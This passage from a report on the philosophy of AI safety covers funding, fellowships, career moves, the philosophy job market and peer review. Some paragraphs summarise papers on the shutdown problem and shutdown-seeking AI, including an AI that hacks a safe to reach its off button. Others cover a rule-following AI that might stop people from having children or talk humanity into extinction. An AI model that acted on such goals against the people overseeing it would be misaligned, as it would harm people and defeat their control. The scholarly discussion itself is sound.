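| Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing | Harding | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2023 |
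| Large Language Models and Biorisk | D'Alessandro, Sharadin | *American Journal of Bioethics* |
| Deontology and safe artificial intelligence | D'Alessandro | *Philosophical Studies*, AI safety issue |
| Instrumental divergence | Gallow | *Philosophical Studies*, AI safety issue |
| Shutdown-seeking AI | Goldstein | *Philosophical Studies*, AI safety issue |
| The shutdown problem | Thornley | *Philosophical Studies*, AI safety issue |
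| Group prioritarianism | Hong | *Philosophical Studies*, AI safety issue |

The other five papers were still drafts when the Center stopped posting news in October 2023, and some may have come out since. They are Thornley's paper on coherence theorems, Goldstein's paper on corrigible AI, Mitchell Barrington's *Absolutist AI*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem*, and a survey of AI deception that Goldstein wrote with Peter Park and others.

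Five of the ten published papers appeared in the special issue that the fellowship had created, and the other five appeared in journals where the fellows had no such advantage. Harding's paper appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, one of the leading journals in its area. She had presented the work in New York that March, so she may well have begun it before the fellowship.

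Counting Frank Hong, Center for AI Safety fellows are first authors of at least eight of the special issue's 22 papers. The Center's news doesn't mention him, but its page *Frank Hong* describes his interest in how to justify human survival when AI systems might benefit from resources far more than people can, which fits the title of his published paper. Harry Lloyd, who wrote the biorisk paper with D'Alessandro and Sharadin, could be the one remaining fellow, which would bring the count to nine. Hong's and Lloyd's papers are both mainly ethics, so the fellowship produced three or four of the issue's eight ethics papers, rather than the two counted without them. That is closer to its share of the decision theory papers, four out of six.

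The grant works out to about $80,000 a paper for 18 papers, or about $68,000 for 21. These figures are upper bounds on the grant money spent per paper, because the grant also covered a workshop on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with specially designed inputs) and prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The fellowship also produced workshops, op-eds and a journal issue. If all twelve fellows received the advertised $60,000, these payments came to $720,000, or about $34,000 a paper for 21 papers. Housing, fees and staff would add to that, and the Center may have spent other money on the programme too.

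### Where the fellows went

The University of Hong Kong gained the most from the fellowship. Nathaniel Sharadin was already an assistant professor there, and Hong was about to start a postdoc. Simon Goldstein moved there from the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy in Australia to become an associate professor, according to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*. Dmitri Gallow had also worked at Dianoia, which the MINT Lab's *J. Dimitri Gallow* calls "the late Dianoia Institute".

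Nicholas Laskowski moved from a California state university to the University of Maryland in the year of the fellowship, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still lists Maryland as his employer. William D'Alessandro went to Oxford on a postdoctoral fellowship through the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions and Britain's public research funder, UKRI (MINT Lab, *William D'Alessandro*).

Thornley seems to have moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His profile, *Elliott Thornley (EJT)*, gives an MIT email address but still lists him as a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has closed. These moves don't show that the fellowship got anyone a job, since the Center presumably chose people who were likely to find one anyway.

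### Smaller grants and shorter fellowships

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) runs a three-month summer fellowship that pairs academics with AI alignment researchers. In 2022 it paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month, and about five came from formal philosophy or philosophy of science. The 2023 programme had 18 fellows and 11 mentors, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for a summer fellowship in March 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*. That is about $13,000 per fellow, compared with at most $119,000 per fellow from the Center's grant, although the Center's fellowship was more than twice as long.

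The organisers of the first PIBBSS summer thought that six to ten of their 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They had hoped for more writing that other researchers could read quickly, and suspected that academic incentives led fellows to aim for papers instead of forum posts. They planned to be more careful about admitting people with "conflicting incentive landscapes". This is awkward for philosophers, who need journal articles to get jobs. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, counted papers as a success and set up a place to publish them.

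The Future Impact Group (FIG) asks for much less time. FIG's *Our Fellowship* describes a 12-week remote programme that takes five to ten hours a week, or 60 to 120 hours in all, compared with about 1,200 hours for seven months of full-time work. Participants work as research associates for experienced project leads. In spring 2025, FIG invited applications for a set of projects called "Philosophy for Safe AI".

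One of Thornley's projects followed up his theorem about patient agents by checking whether training AI agents to be impatient would keep them under control. He expected participants to aim first for a blog post. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University wanted trained philosophers to work with her on what "values" means in value alignment. Half of the 12 people or groups leading projects worked on AI sentience and moral status instead of safety. Five of the 12 were at the Global Priorities Institute, whose philosophers had also led an earlier round in Oxford.

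Open Philanthropy also made smaller grants, including $15,524 to the University of Washington in 2022 for Jared Moore to develop a course, according to its *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development*. The foundation also ran an essay competition, the AI Worldviews Contest. Kirk-Giannini's Alignment Forum profile, *Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini*, lists an essay that he and Goldstein entered while both were on a fellowship funded by the foundation.

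Kasirzadeh had a different philanthropic funder, Schmidt Sciences. Its profile *Atoosa Kasirzadeh* lists her as a 2023 early career fellow in the AI2050 programme, working on alignment. She also works part-time at Google DeepMind.

### Foundations and public funders outside AI safety

Older funders mostly support philosophy of AI in general, and some of that money reaches people who write about safety. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation contributes to the journal *Philosophy of AI*, and Vincent Müller holds an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship at Erlangen. His award is for research on the ethics and philosophy of AI, so he can choose whether to write about existential risk without having to please a donor who cares about it.

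The Carlsberg Foundation, a research funder set up by the Danish brewery's founder, paid for the University of Copenhagen's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety*, which invited scholars to "characterise, map, and critique" the field. Submissions were due by 1 July 2026. The two-day programme lists 17 talks and three keynotes. The keynote speakers include Shazeda Ahmed, whose study of the AI safety community Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, and the journalist Adam Becker.

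Some of the talks criticise the politics of AI safety, such as Eugene Kim's "AI Safety as an Instrument of AI Hegemony". Others discuss harms the speakers think the field has missed. Ilias Chalkidis, for instance, calls deskilling and addiction "overlooked AI risks". His talk would count as AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. Only Eloise Soulier's title asks directly what philosophy should contribute.

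Critics also have funding from Carlsberg, so they don't depend on the foundations they criticise. But that money paid for one workshop, which costs far less than a year of salaries, so it isn't evidence that the two sides have similar resources.

### University centres

Sharadin created the benchmarking workshop at the University of Hong Kong's AI & Humanity Lab while he was a fellow at the Center for AI Safety. Seth Lazar was a visiting professor in the university's philosophy school in 2024–25, according to his MINT Lab CV. Goldstein and Hong also went there, so a department already interested in AI now has an unusual number of people who have spent months thinking about safety.

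Lazar founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University. He says in *Bio* that he leads its projects in "philosophy of computing and AI safety". Three former fellows of the Center (D'Alessandro, Gallow and Laskowski) are or were research affiliates of the lab. An affiliation can mean little more than being listed on a website, but it connects people who began by working on the shutdown problem or instrumental convergence to a lab with roots in moral and political philosophy. Gallow's MINT page lists his main interest as the intersection of AI and rational choice theory.

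Oxford had the longest history with the subject and has lost two institutes. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. In its final statement, quoted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy. It said that the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is the institute's side of the dispute. If it is right, a generous donor couldn't have saved the institute, which closed because the university would not let it raise money or hire.

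The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) operated from 2018 to the end of July 2025. Hilary Greaves was its founding director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her. GPI studied how to do the most good, and its work on AI safety grew out of that question. The institute's *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure but says a community of researchers will continue parts of its work.

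AI safety was a fairly small part of GPI's output. Its philosophy list has 13 items under risks from AI, compared with about 40 under future generations, existential risk and related questions. Six of the 13 are journal articles, and three of those, by Adam Bales, Thornley and David Thorstad, appeared in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies*. Bales's paper on AI takeover appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. GPI therefore produced a noticeable share of the papers in the best journals with only a few people working on the subject.

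The Global Priorities Institute also helped decide which papers counted as the literature. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, part of its research agenda, includes the question of whether advanced AI should follow a particular moral theory and, if so, which one. It refers readers to 2023 drafts by Barrington and D'Alessandro, both written during the Center's fellowship. New fields often rely on drafts because researchers don't want to wait two years for a journal to publish them. But a student who used the agenda as a guide would have started with papers by people in a small network, before referees from outside it had approved them.

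At least until recently, Oxford still employed people who work on AI safety. D'Alessandro was there on public funding in 2025, and Lazar is a distinguished research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Neither arrangement replaces GPI, which held 20 academic workshops and had a working paper series open to outsiders.

Erlangen has a professor of philosophy of AI, Müller, and a research centre in the field, PAIR, which was still holding workshops in late 2025. Müller gave a guest lecture to the Center's fellows in 2023, two years after he and Michael Cannon published their criticism of the argument for existential risk.

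Carnegie Mellon has at least two groups of people working on the subject. Kasirzadeh is an assistant professor in both philosophy and a department of software and society. Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, of the FOCAL lab, helped lead a FIG project on training AI systems to assist with decision theory. They wanted to collect good and bad criticisms of philosophical arguments and train a model to tell them apart. A joint post like Kasirzadeh's may be easier to justify at a university with a strong computer science school, where philosophers can find colleagues who build the systems they write about.

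The workshop on critical AI safety distinguishes Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of AI from the other hosts. Five of the 17 talks are by people at the University of Copenhagen. In one of them, Nina Rajcic questions whether goal-directedness is a property of an AI system or depends on the observer. This matters to AI safety because the shutdown problem and instrumental convergence both assume that AI systems have goals.

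At smaller centres, AI safety can be a minor part of the work. The CCSD at the University of Kansas features Oluwaseun Sanwoolu's paper on Kantian ethics and alignment alongside work on AI companions, the dignity of judges and a Neal Stephenson novel. For its *Visiting Fellowship*, the Institute of Philosophy invited applicants to visit London in 2025 and present work on any topic in the philosophy of AI, and it offered accommodation for three fellows in a shared apartment.

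### Do the donors choose the questions?

The Center's fellowship changed what some people worked on. Goldstein's main field before AI was philosophical logic. D'Alessandro's earlier papers, listed by the University of Oxford, are mostly about mathematical proof and explanation. Both have continued to work on AI since the fellowship ended. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are already curious about it, so some of this change would probably have happened without the money. But a philosopher who needs to publish in logic to get promoted can't easily take seven months off to learn about language models, and the fellowship's $60,000 makes that much easier.

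The fellows also wrote about topics outside their donor's interest in catastrophe. Four wrote about whether language models could replace people in psychology experiments, and Sharadin wrote about medical patients who can't make decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini published an op-ed in the *Boston Globe* arguing that present harms from AI are worrying as well as future ones. This range is some evidence against the view that donors dictate the questions. The fellows may have had this freedom partly because Open Philanthropy had already handed over the money and the Center was running the programme.

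Whether donors influence researchers' conclusions is harder to test. Defenders of these foundations can point out that the foundations paid for criticism. Gallow used his fellowship to question instrumental convergence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents, which use a language model to reason about how to achieve their goals, make an existential catastrophe less likely, a conclusion that no one would commission to frighten people.

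Fellows were less critical than the other contributors to the special issue, though. Only one of the fellows' eight or nine papers, Gallow's, disputes a prominent claim or method, compared with four of the other 13 or 14. These numbers are far too small to show that the funding made fellows less critical, and the Center may have attracted people who already found the arguments for AI risk plausible. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, who argue in *AI safety* that safety measures could make things worse, were not among the known fellows.

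Thorstad is a better example of a critic supported from inside. While he was at GPI, the institute circulated his paper against the singularity hypothesis, and its publication list includes his articles in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* questioning the enormous value that some philosophers place on reducing existential risk. GPI belonged to the same effective altruist movement as Open Philanthropy, and its mission depended on questions like these, so it was employing a critic of ideas that many of his colleagues held. His case shows that the movement tolerated serious dissent, but not that any particular donor asked for it.

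Gallow, Goldstein and Thorstad all dispute parts of the case for AI risk using methods that people in AI safety respect. Some of the speakers in Copenhagen think the field itself serves the interests of AI companies, and their workshop had a different funder. AI safety donors may have rejected such critics, or the critics may never have applied, since it would be a little strange to ask a foundation for a grant to argue that its whole programme is a mistake. A list of rejected applications would help to decide between these explanations, but donors rarely publish one.

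Some donors attach written conditions to their funding. The Future of Life Institute supports PhD students and postdocs in AI safety, although not philosophers in particular. Its Buterin fellows must agree to give half of their gross pay to a charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing. Under the same terms, a philosopher who took a part-time job at DeepMind, as Kasirzadeh has, would give up half of that income. The condition concerns where fellows work rather than what they conclude, but it could discourage them from getting experience that makes philosophical work on AI better informed.

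Donors can also withdraw their support. In 2022 Zhang said the Center would be excited to run its philosophy fellowship again if the first one went well. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* now lists it among past projects, while a shorter AI Fellowship covers institutions and policy. The University of Georgia School of Law's *Turner, Christian* describes a law professor joining a three-month fellowship at the Center with colleagues from law, economics and international relations. Funding may be one reason for the change. In October 2023, two months after the philosophy fellowship ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center as an "exit grant", enough for about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

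The Future of Life Institute has also stopped taking fellowship applications for autumn 2026 while it reconsiders its programme, with no date for resuming. A graduate student who planned to live on that money will need other funding. Goldstein, Sharadin and Laskowski can continue their research because universities pay their salaries.

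## How many academic jobs are there for philosophers of AI safety?

Universities advertise many jobs in the philosophy of AI but very few in AI safety. In autumn 2026, about one in five ads on PhilJobs, the main site for philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world, mentioned AI, and about one in a hundred mentioned AI safety.

The best evidence on AI jobs in general comes from *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026) by Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University who often analyses that market. Lassiter used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, to search PhilJobs ads from 2013 to 2026 for AI and related terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "robotics". The share of ads that mentioned AI rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. It peaked in 2020, fell, and didn't recover until 2023.

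Junior posts have made up more than half of the total since 2015, but Lassiter counts tenure-track jobs, postdocs and other fixed-term posts all as junior. He finds that 2016 was the last complete year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones, and he takes this as a sign that departments see AI as a long-term investment.

Among employers who use PhilJobs, those in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong hire the most, but many universities outside the English-speaking world advertise elsewhere.

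Lassiter also checked how many of the AI ads mention philosophy of technology, an older field that draws on Heidegger, phenomenology and feminist philosophy of science. Only about 14 per cent did. He concludes that departments hiring in AI are ignoring historical and non-analytic traditions, and he thinks this will hinder future work.

The 14 per cent is probably too low, because his keyword search misses some philosophy of technology ads. He checked only 50 of the remaining ads from each year by hand, so even if none of the 50 is about philosophy of technology, up to 7 per cent of the remaining ads could be. Departments also don't usually list every tradition they would welcome, though a few do. One ad from September 2026 asks for a specialist in the ethics of AI who can also teach continental, Latin American or feminist philosophy, among other areas.

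### How far off could 16 per cent be?

Lassiter removed from his results 27 ads that had nothing to do with AI, 15 of them from Wake Forest University. A second search found 32 AI ads that the first had missed because they used terms such as "algorithmic fairness". He then estimated from samples that about 11 per cent of the ads in his AI set still didn't belong there (95 per cent confidence interval: 6 to 19 per cent), and that the rate of missed ads was about 2 per cent (1 to 4 per cent). He thinks roughly 100 to 280 ads were missed over the whole period.

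Of every 100 ads in 2025, the search put 16 in the AI set. Removing 11 per cent of those leaves about 14, or between 13 and 15 using the interval. The 2 per cent of ads that were missed must be a share of the 84 outside the AI set, because 2 per cent of the AI ads would come to 100 only if there were 5,000 of them, far more than there were. Two per cent of 84 is 1.7, and adding that brings the total back to almost 16.

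The extreme ends of both intervals give a range of 14 to 18 per cent, as does Lassiter's own allowance of up to 15 per cent either way. He thinks most of the wrongly included ads are from 2013 to 2018, so the 2025 figure may need less correction than this.

The figure for 2013 is much less reliable. If the search also missed 2 per cent of the other ads that year, the true share was closer to 3 per cent than to 1 per cent, and it has since grown between fivefold and sixfold rather than sixteenfold.

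Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, complains that the method is unclear. If Lassiter was matching keywords, Meyvis asks, what did he need a language model for? One of Lassiter's own examples supports the complaint. His search missed ads that used the phrase "trustworthy AI", so it can't simply have looked for "AI" anywhere in the text. Meyvis would have labelled this year's ads by hand, since there were only a couple of hundred. (He also recommends a stronger model than "Sonnet 3.6", but Lassiter used a later version.)

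### More AI jobs, or fewer jobs?

Meyvis argues from Lassiter's chart that AI's share of job ads rose between 2023 and 2025 because departments posted fewer ads of other kinds, while the number of AI ads stayed about the same.

PhilJobs displays a running total of the jobs in its database, which allows a rough check of Meyvis's explanation. The total was 9,971 in late October 2021, according to an archived page (PhilJobs 2021), 12,796 in October 2024 and 14,482 by mid-October 2026. PhilJobs therefore added about 960 jobs a year in the first period and 835 a year in the second, a fall of 13 per cent. If there were 134 AI jobs a year throughout, their share would have risen from 14 to 16 per cent. These periods don't match calendar years, so this shows only that Meyvis's explanation could account for a rise of about two percentage points.

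A fall in the total number of ads on PhilJobs can't alone explain the growth in AI's share since 2013. If the number of AI ads had stayed the same, PhilJobs would have had to lose about 94 per cent of its ads for that share to rise from 1 to 16 per cent.

The total number of job ads also affects the earlier peak in AI's share. Lassiter mentions the publicity around GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, but he says that the number of AI ads held steady afterwards while other hiring recovered from the pandemic. If so, the fall in share after 2020 is not evidence that departments were losing interest in AI.

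In *the demand for philosophy of ai in job ads is as huge*, a post on his widely read philosophy blog, Leiter (2026) cites Lassiter's study for the claim that more than 20 per cent of ads now mention AI. That must be the figure for 2026, and it covers only part of the year, because Lassiter published on 2 June, months before most departments advertise their permanent jobs. PhilJobs added only about 240 jobs between early January and late April, so ten misclassified ads would change the share by about four percentage points.

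Later ads suggest that 20 per cent was about right. Of the 100 newest ads on PhilJobs on 9 October 2024, four mentioned AI in the job title, area of specialisation or area of competence. The newest 100 on 16 October 2026 included 24 that did. Each set of 100 covers a little under four weeks, so this time the number of AI ads rose as well as the share. Meyvis's explanation may be right for 2023 to 2025, but it doesn't fit autumn 2026.

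These counts use only the brief details on the PhilJobs list and leave out closed ads. They are lower than Lassiter's for that reason, and perhaps also because he searched for more terms. Of the 191 ads on the August 2025 and January 2026 lists, 20 were AI ads, or about 10 per cent, compared with his 16 per cent for 2025.

Daily Nous also published Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*. In his introduction, the site's editor suggests that much of the recent activity is "catch-up", as AI draws level with other applied fields such as bioethics. On the October 2024 list, AI and health or medicine had four ads each. Two years later, AI had 24 and health or medicine had seven. The editor could still be right, since a new field has to hire faster than an old one to catch up, but at this rate AI will catch up soon.

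### Two ads for AI safety

The table counts the newest 100 ads on each of six dates, except August 2025, when there were only 91. Seventeen ads appear on both the October and November 2026 lists, and about a dozen on both the January and April lists.

| Date of PhilJobs list | Ads | Mention AI | Mention AI safety | AI ads for fixed-term posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
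| 31 August 2025 | 91 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 January 2026 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Late April 2026 | 100 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| 16 October 2026 | 100 | 24 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 November 2026 | 100 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

Without the duplicates, there are about 560 ads. AI comes up in 73 of them and AI safety in two. None mentions alignment.

One of the two, posted on 15 October 2026, is for a tenure-track assistant or associate professor whose area of specialization is "AI Ethics or Safety". Because of the "or", the department could hire someone who has never written about alignment. On 1 December, PhilJobs listed about 95 tenure-track and permanent posts. Roughly a quarter mentioned AI, and this was still the only one that mentioned safety.

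The other is a fixed-term postdoc with Embedded EthiCS, a programme that brings ethics teaching into computer science courses. The ad appeared in the PhilJobs list on 10 November 2026, with "AI Safety & Governance" as one of five specialisms. An Embedded EthiCS ad from September 2024 left the area of specialisation open. If both ads come from the same programme, it started asking for AI safety between the two.

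PhilJobs adds about 835 jobs a year, so two ads in 560 would mean three such jobs a year. Both ads come from the last two lists, which have 183 different ads between them, and that rate would mean nine a year. Two ads are too few for a reliable estimate, but both figures are far below the more than 130 AI jobs a year that Lassiter's 16 per cent would imply.

Some jobs suit AI safety researchers even though the ads don't use the term "AI safety". In November 2025 the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre advertised on PhilJobs for a research assistant professor in the philosophy of AI or the ethics of risk. Someone who works on extinction from AI would be an obvious candidate. PhilJobs had listed a job with almost the same title and specialisms that April, so the two ads may be for the same post. In October 2026 a Global Priorities Research Group was looking for postdocs in any area. Judging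 by its name, the group seems to be interested in the questions that Oxford's Global Priorities Institute studied before it closed.

There are more jobs on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition. A 2025 postdoc on algorithm bias would count, although the brief details in its ad mention neither AI nor safety. So would many jobs in AI ethics, depending on what the person hired decides to work on.

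### What the other AI jobs are about

The October and November 2026 lists contain 36 different AI ads. The table sorts them by the specialism the department asked for, and a few could go in more than one row.

| Subject | Tenure-track or permanent | Fixed-term | Contract type open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ethics of AI, or AI and values | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
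| Philosophy of AI in general | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Mind and consciousness | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Of the 36 jobs, 26 are in the ethics of AI or general philosophy of AI, and AI safety researchers could apply for most of these. Six of the 36 list AI only as an area of competence, which means the department wants someone who can teach it but may do research on something else, such as bioethics or epistemology.

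There are about as many ads for work on consciousness as for work on safety. They include a postdoc at the University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative and an assistant professorship in consciousness studies, for which AI is one of several sciences the candidate might know. The Toronto postdoc is also the only job in the 73 AI ads that calls for decision theory, although several of the best-known contributors to AI safety specialise in it. Philosophers who prove theorems about AI shutdown might have better prospects in formal epistemology.

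Ads posted elsewhere show the same emphasis on AI ethics or AI in general. *Assistant/Associate/Professor*, an ad on the careers site of AAAI, a society for AI researchers, is for a tenure-track post in the philosophy of AI at the University of Michigan, starting in August 2026. Rice University also advertised there for an assistant professor to help lead its work on technology ethics and responsible AI. Rice left the area of specialisation open but said it would look especially favourably on candidates who could contribute to epistemology and the philosophy of science. An epistemologist who had recently started writing about AI might suit Rice better than someone who had worked on alignment for years.

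Leiter predicts "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have expertise in AI. Meyvis replies that nobody has long experience with generative AI, and that philosophers have often been useful when everyone else was ignorant too. An earlier Daily Nous discussion, *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise*, raised the question of whether people with little training in AI were getting these jobs. None of the three compares the people hired with those hired in other fields, which would be necessary to settle the matter.

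### Permanent and fixed-term posts

AI jobs in autumn 2026 were more secure than other philosophy jobs. On the October list, three of the 24 AI ads (13 per cent) were for fixed-term posts, compared with 27 of the other 76 (36 per cent). This supports Lassiter's view that departments expect AI to last as a subject.

Departments advertise most tenure-track jobs in the autumn and fill temporary gaps in the spring, so a study that stops in June includes too high a share of temporary jobs in its last year. On the PhilJobs list in late April 2026, six of the 13 AI ads were for fixed-term posts, and a seventh was for a postdoc whose contract type was open.

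Universities seem to be paying for most of these jobs themselves. In autumn 2026 at least 27 of the 36 posts were tenure-track or permanent, whereas posts funded by outside grants should mostly be fixed-term. Donors can endow permanent chairs, though, and the PhilJobs lists don't show who pays. A graduate student who commented on Lassiter's study at Daily Nous guessed that external funding explains much of the hiring, but had also heard of a British department that wanted to hire in AI because its students were asking for a course.

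Student demand is a better explanation for permanent jobs, though another commenter pointed out that you don't need to be a specialist in AI to teach a course on it. Departments may want a specialist anyway, to supervise PhD students or to apply for grants.

AI safety has depended much more on temporary, donor-funded posts, such as the Center for AI Safety's seven-month fellowships in 2023. Fixed-term posts in general AI ethics are also common. *1-year postdoc in AI ethics at Cincinnati*, an ad on the philosophers' mailing list PHILOS-L, is for a researcher whose work fits the host centre's interest in "explainable, ethical, and trustworthy AI". Someone who studies how to make models understandable could fit that description and call the work AI safety, but would need another job within a year.

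Job ads also don't show how many people are hired. A tenure-track post on "philosophical issues raised by AI or related technologies" appeared on PhilJobs in October 2024 and again in October 2026, both times closing on 21 October. Either the department failed to fill it the first time or it was hiring a second person. A postdoc in philosophy of mind and AI appeared in March 2025, September 2025 and October 2026. Neither Lassiter's study nor these lists can show whether a department is growing or repeatedly advertising the same job.

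Philosophers who want a job devoted to alignment may have to look outside universities. In September 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed, under "AI safety & policy", a full-time research scientist post in philosophy at Resolution, an organisation in Berkeley, to do original work in philosophy and AI alignment. The ad does not offer tenure. It uses the word "alignment", which appeared in none of the roughly 560 ads on the PhilJobs lists.

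## How does peer review in philosophy cope with forum posts, preprints and fast-changing AI?

Journals still take months to review a paper on AI safety, while readers on LessWrong and similar forums can criticise a draft on the day it appears. Several papers in the AI safety issue of *Philosophical Studies* went through both. In the two cases where the draft and the published paper are easiest to compare, referees mostly made the authors answer other philosophers, and forum readers raised more objections about how AI systems work. Neither process was good at making sure earlier ideas got credit.

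### From draft to acceptance

An established forum user can post a draft without approval. Readers vote on it and comment, often under pseudonyms, and the author can reply, edit the post or ignore the comments. Anyone who knows something relevant can join in, including people unknown to journal editors. But commenters don't have to read the whole draft first, and nobody decides at the end whether the argument is good enough.

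A journal with double-anonymous review asks the author to remove their name from the paper. An editor either rejects it at once or sends it to referees, usually two or three, who advise on whether to publish. They often ask for changes, and the author has to make them or explain why not. Referees, unlike forum commenters, can therefore force an author to deal with an objection. But if none of the referees knows machine learning, they can easily miss mistakes about it.

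| | Forum post | Journal paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets it in | The author | An editor |
| Who criticises it | Anyone who turns up | Two or three people the editor chose |
| Who knows the author's name | Everyone | The editor, and in theory not the referees |
| What the author owes critics | Nothing | A revision or an explanation |
| What outsiders see | The whole argument, and a score | The final paper |
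| Later changes | The author can edit or replace it | The text stays fixed, apart from formal corrections |

### One paper over two years

William D'Alessandro's paper on moral duties and AI shows how long the journal route can take. On 27 May 2023, he posted part of the draft on a forum as *Is Deontological AI Safe?* and asked readers for feedback (D'Alessandro 2023). He posted another part separately as *Safe AI and moral AI*. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the full paper on 25 May 2024 and put it online on 13 June. It appeared in the July 2025 issue, more than two years after he had asked for feedback.

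D'Alessandro posted the draft about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. One reader replied with a summary he had made with GPT-4 and its predecessor, using a script he wrote because long articles didn't fit into either model's memory. By July 2025 the leading systems included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which could take in the whole paper at once.

The delay did little damage to D'Alessandro's main argument. Many philosophers who believe in moral duties think the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing benefits. Having a child creates someone who will suffer as well as enjoy life. If the good in a typical life doesn't vastly outweigh the bad, this view implies that having children is wrong. An AI system that accepted this conclusion, and expected people to create enormous numbers of new beings with its help, might try to stop them. None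 of these steps depends on what a particular model can do, so the argument was no stronger or weaker in 2025 than in 2023.

Claims about current systems go out of date much faster. D'Alessandro says that language models have "shown promise" at sorting actions into moral categories, a claim that could be too weak or too strong a year later. He updated some of this before publication. The draft cites one work on giving AI systems duties and prohibitions, while the published paper cites six, the latest from 2024.

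Assumptions about what developers will do can also become outdated during review. D'Alessandro chose which moral theories to examine partly by assuming that developers would favour the ones philosophers have developed best and accept most widely. If companies settled on another method while the paper was under review, his argument would still be valid but less relevant.

D'Alessandro credits the referees' influence in at least six footnotes. One referee doubted that an AI would feel responsible for what its future versions do. D'Alessandro replied with a long note on personal identity, comparing a modified AI to someone who expects brain surgery to turn him into a sadist. Another question was whether an AI that follows strict moral rules could permissibly talk humanity into extinction.

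The published paper also gives a better account of the philosophical literature. In the draft, D'Alessandro considers an AI that commits some wrongs now to avoid committing more later, and says this isn't much in the spirit of mainstream deontology. In the published version, he says the view that permits this has several prominent defenders and cites three. He doesn't say whether a referee told him about them.

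Forum readers had different concerns. One, who described his view as a software engineer's intuition, thought of moral rules as shortcuts that work in ordinary situations, and he expected them to fail a powerful AI because it would meet many strange ones. He also said that most people in AI alignment thought about ethics in terms of consequences, and he wondered whether D'Alessandro had found the same. The question is useful because the paper is about the dangers of an AI that follows duties, and few people may have been planning to build one.

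### How long the journals took

The table gives dates for five papers. The first date is when a draft became public for the three papers in *Philosophical Studies*, and when the journal received the paper for the other two.

| Paper | Journal | Starting date | Accepted | Online | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Alessandro, on deontology | *Philosophical Studies* | Draft, 27 May 2023 | 25 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 383 |
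| Goldstein and Robinson, on shutdown-seeking AI | *Philosophical Studies* | Draft, 31 May 2023 | 30 December 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 372 |
| Thornley, on the shutdown problem | *Philosophical Studies* | Draft, 23 October 2023 | 8 April 2024 | 19 June 2024 | 240 |
| Gabriel, on alignment | *Minds and Machines* | Received, 22 February 2020 | 26 August 2020 | 1 October 2020 | 222 |
| McDonald, on Kantian AI | *AI and Ethics* | Received, 3 March 2022 | 6 April 2022 | 25 April 2022 | 53 |

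The first three totals overstate the time spent on review, because the authors presumably kept working on their drafts before submitting them. *Philosophical Studies* prints each paper's acceptance date but not its submission date, so outsiders can't calculate the exact review time. If all three papers arrived by the deadline of 1 November 2023, the journal took at least 59 days to accept Goldstein and Robinson's, 159 days for Thornley's and 206 days for D'Alessandro's.

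Referees weren't responsible for all of the delay. The University of Hong Kong's record for Goldstein and Robinson (2024) gives 6 June 2024 as the date of issue, more than five months after acceptance. D'Alessandro's paper came out only 19 days after acceptance. The journal accepted the three papers over almost five months but put them online within two weeks of one another.

The fastest acceptance took 34 days and was for a commentary in *AI and Ethics*. McDonald's *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) responded to three writers who wanted to program machines with a version of Kant's ethics. Referees can assess a short response to existing articles more quickly than a new theory, so this isn't good evidence that the journal is fast in general.

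### "This has been proposed before"

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had posted *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on LessWrong by 31 May 2023. They proposed building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down, and letting them do so once they have finished their work. For example, developers worried about an AI learning to hack could put its off button in a safe with an electronic lock, and offer to open the safe when the work is done. If the AI learned to hack before then, it would open the safe and turn itself off instead of harming anyone.

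They also argue in the draft that shutdown is an unusually safe goal. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips might never be quite certain that it had succeeded and might keep using resources to check, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything further.

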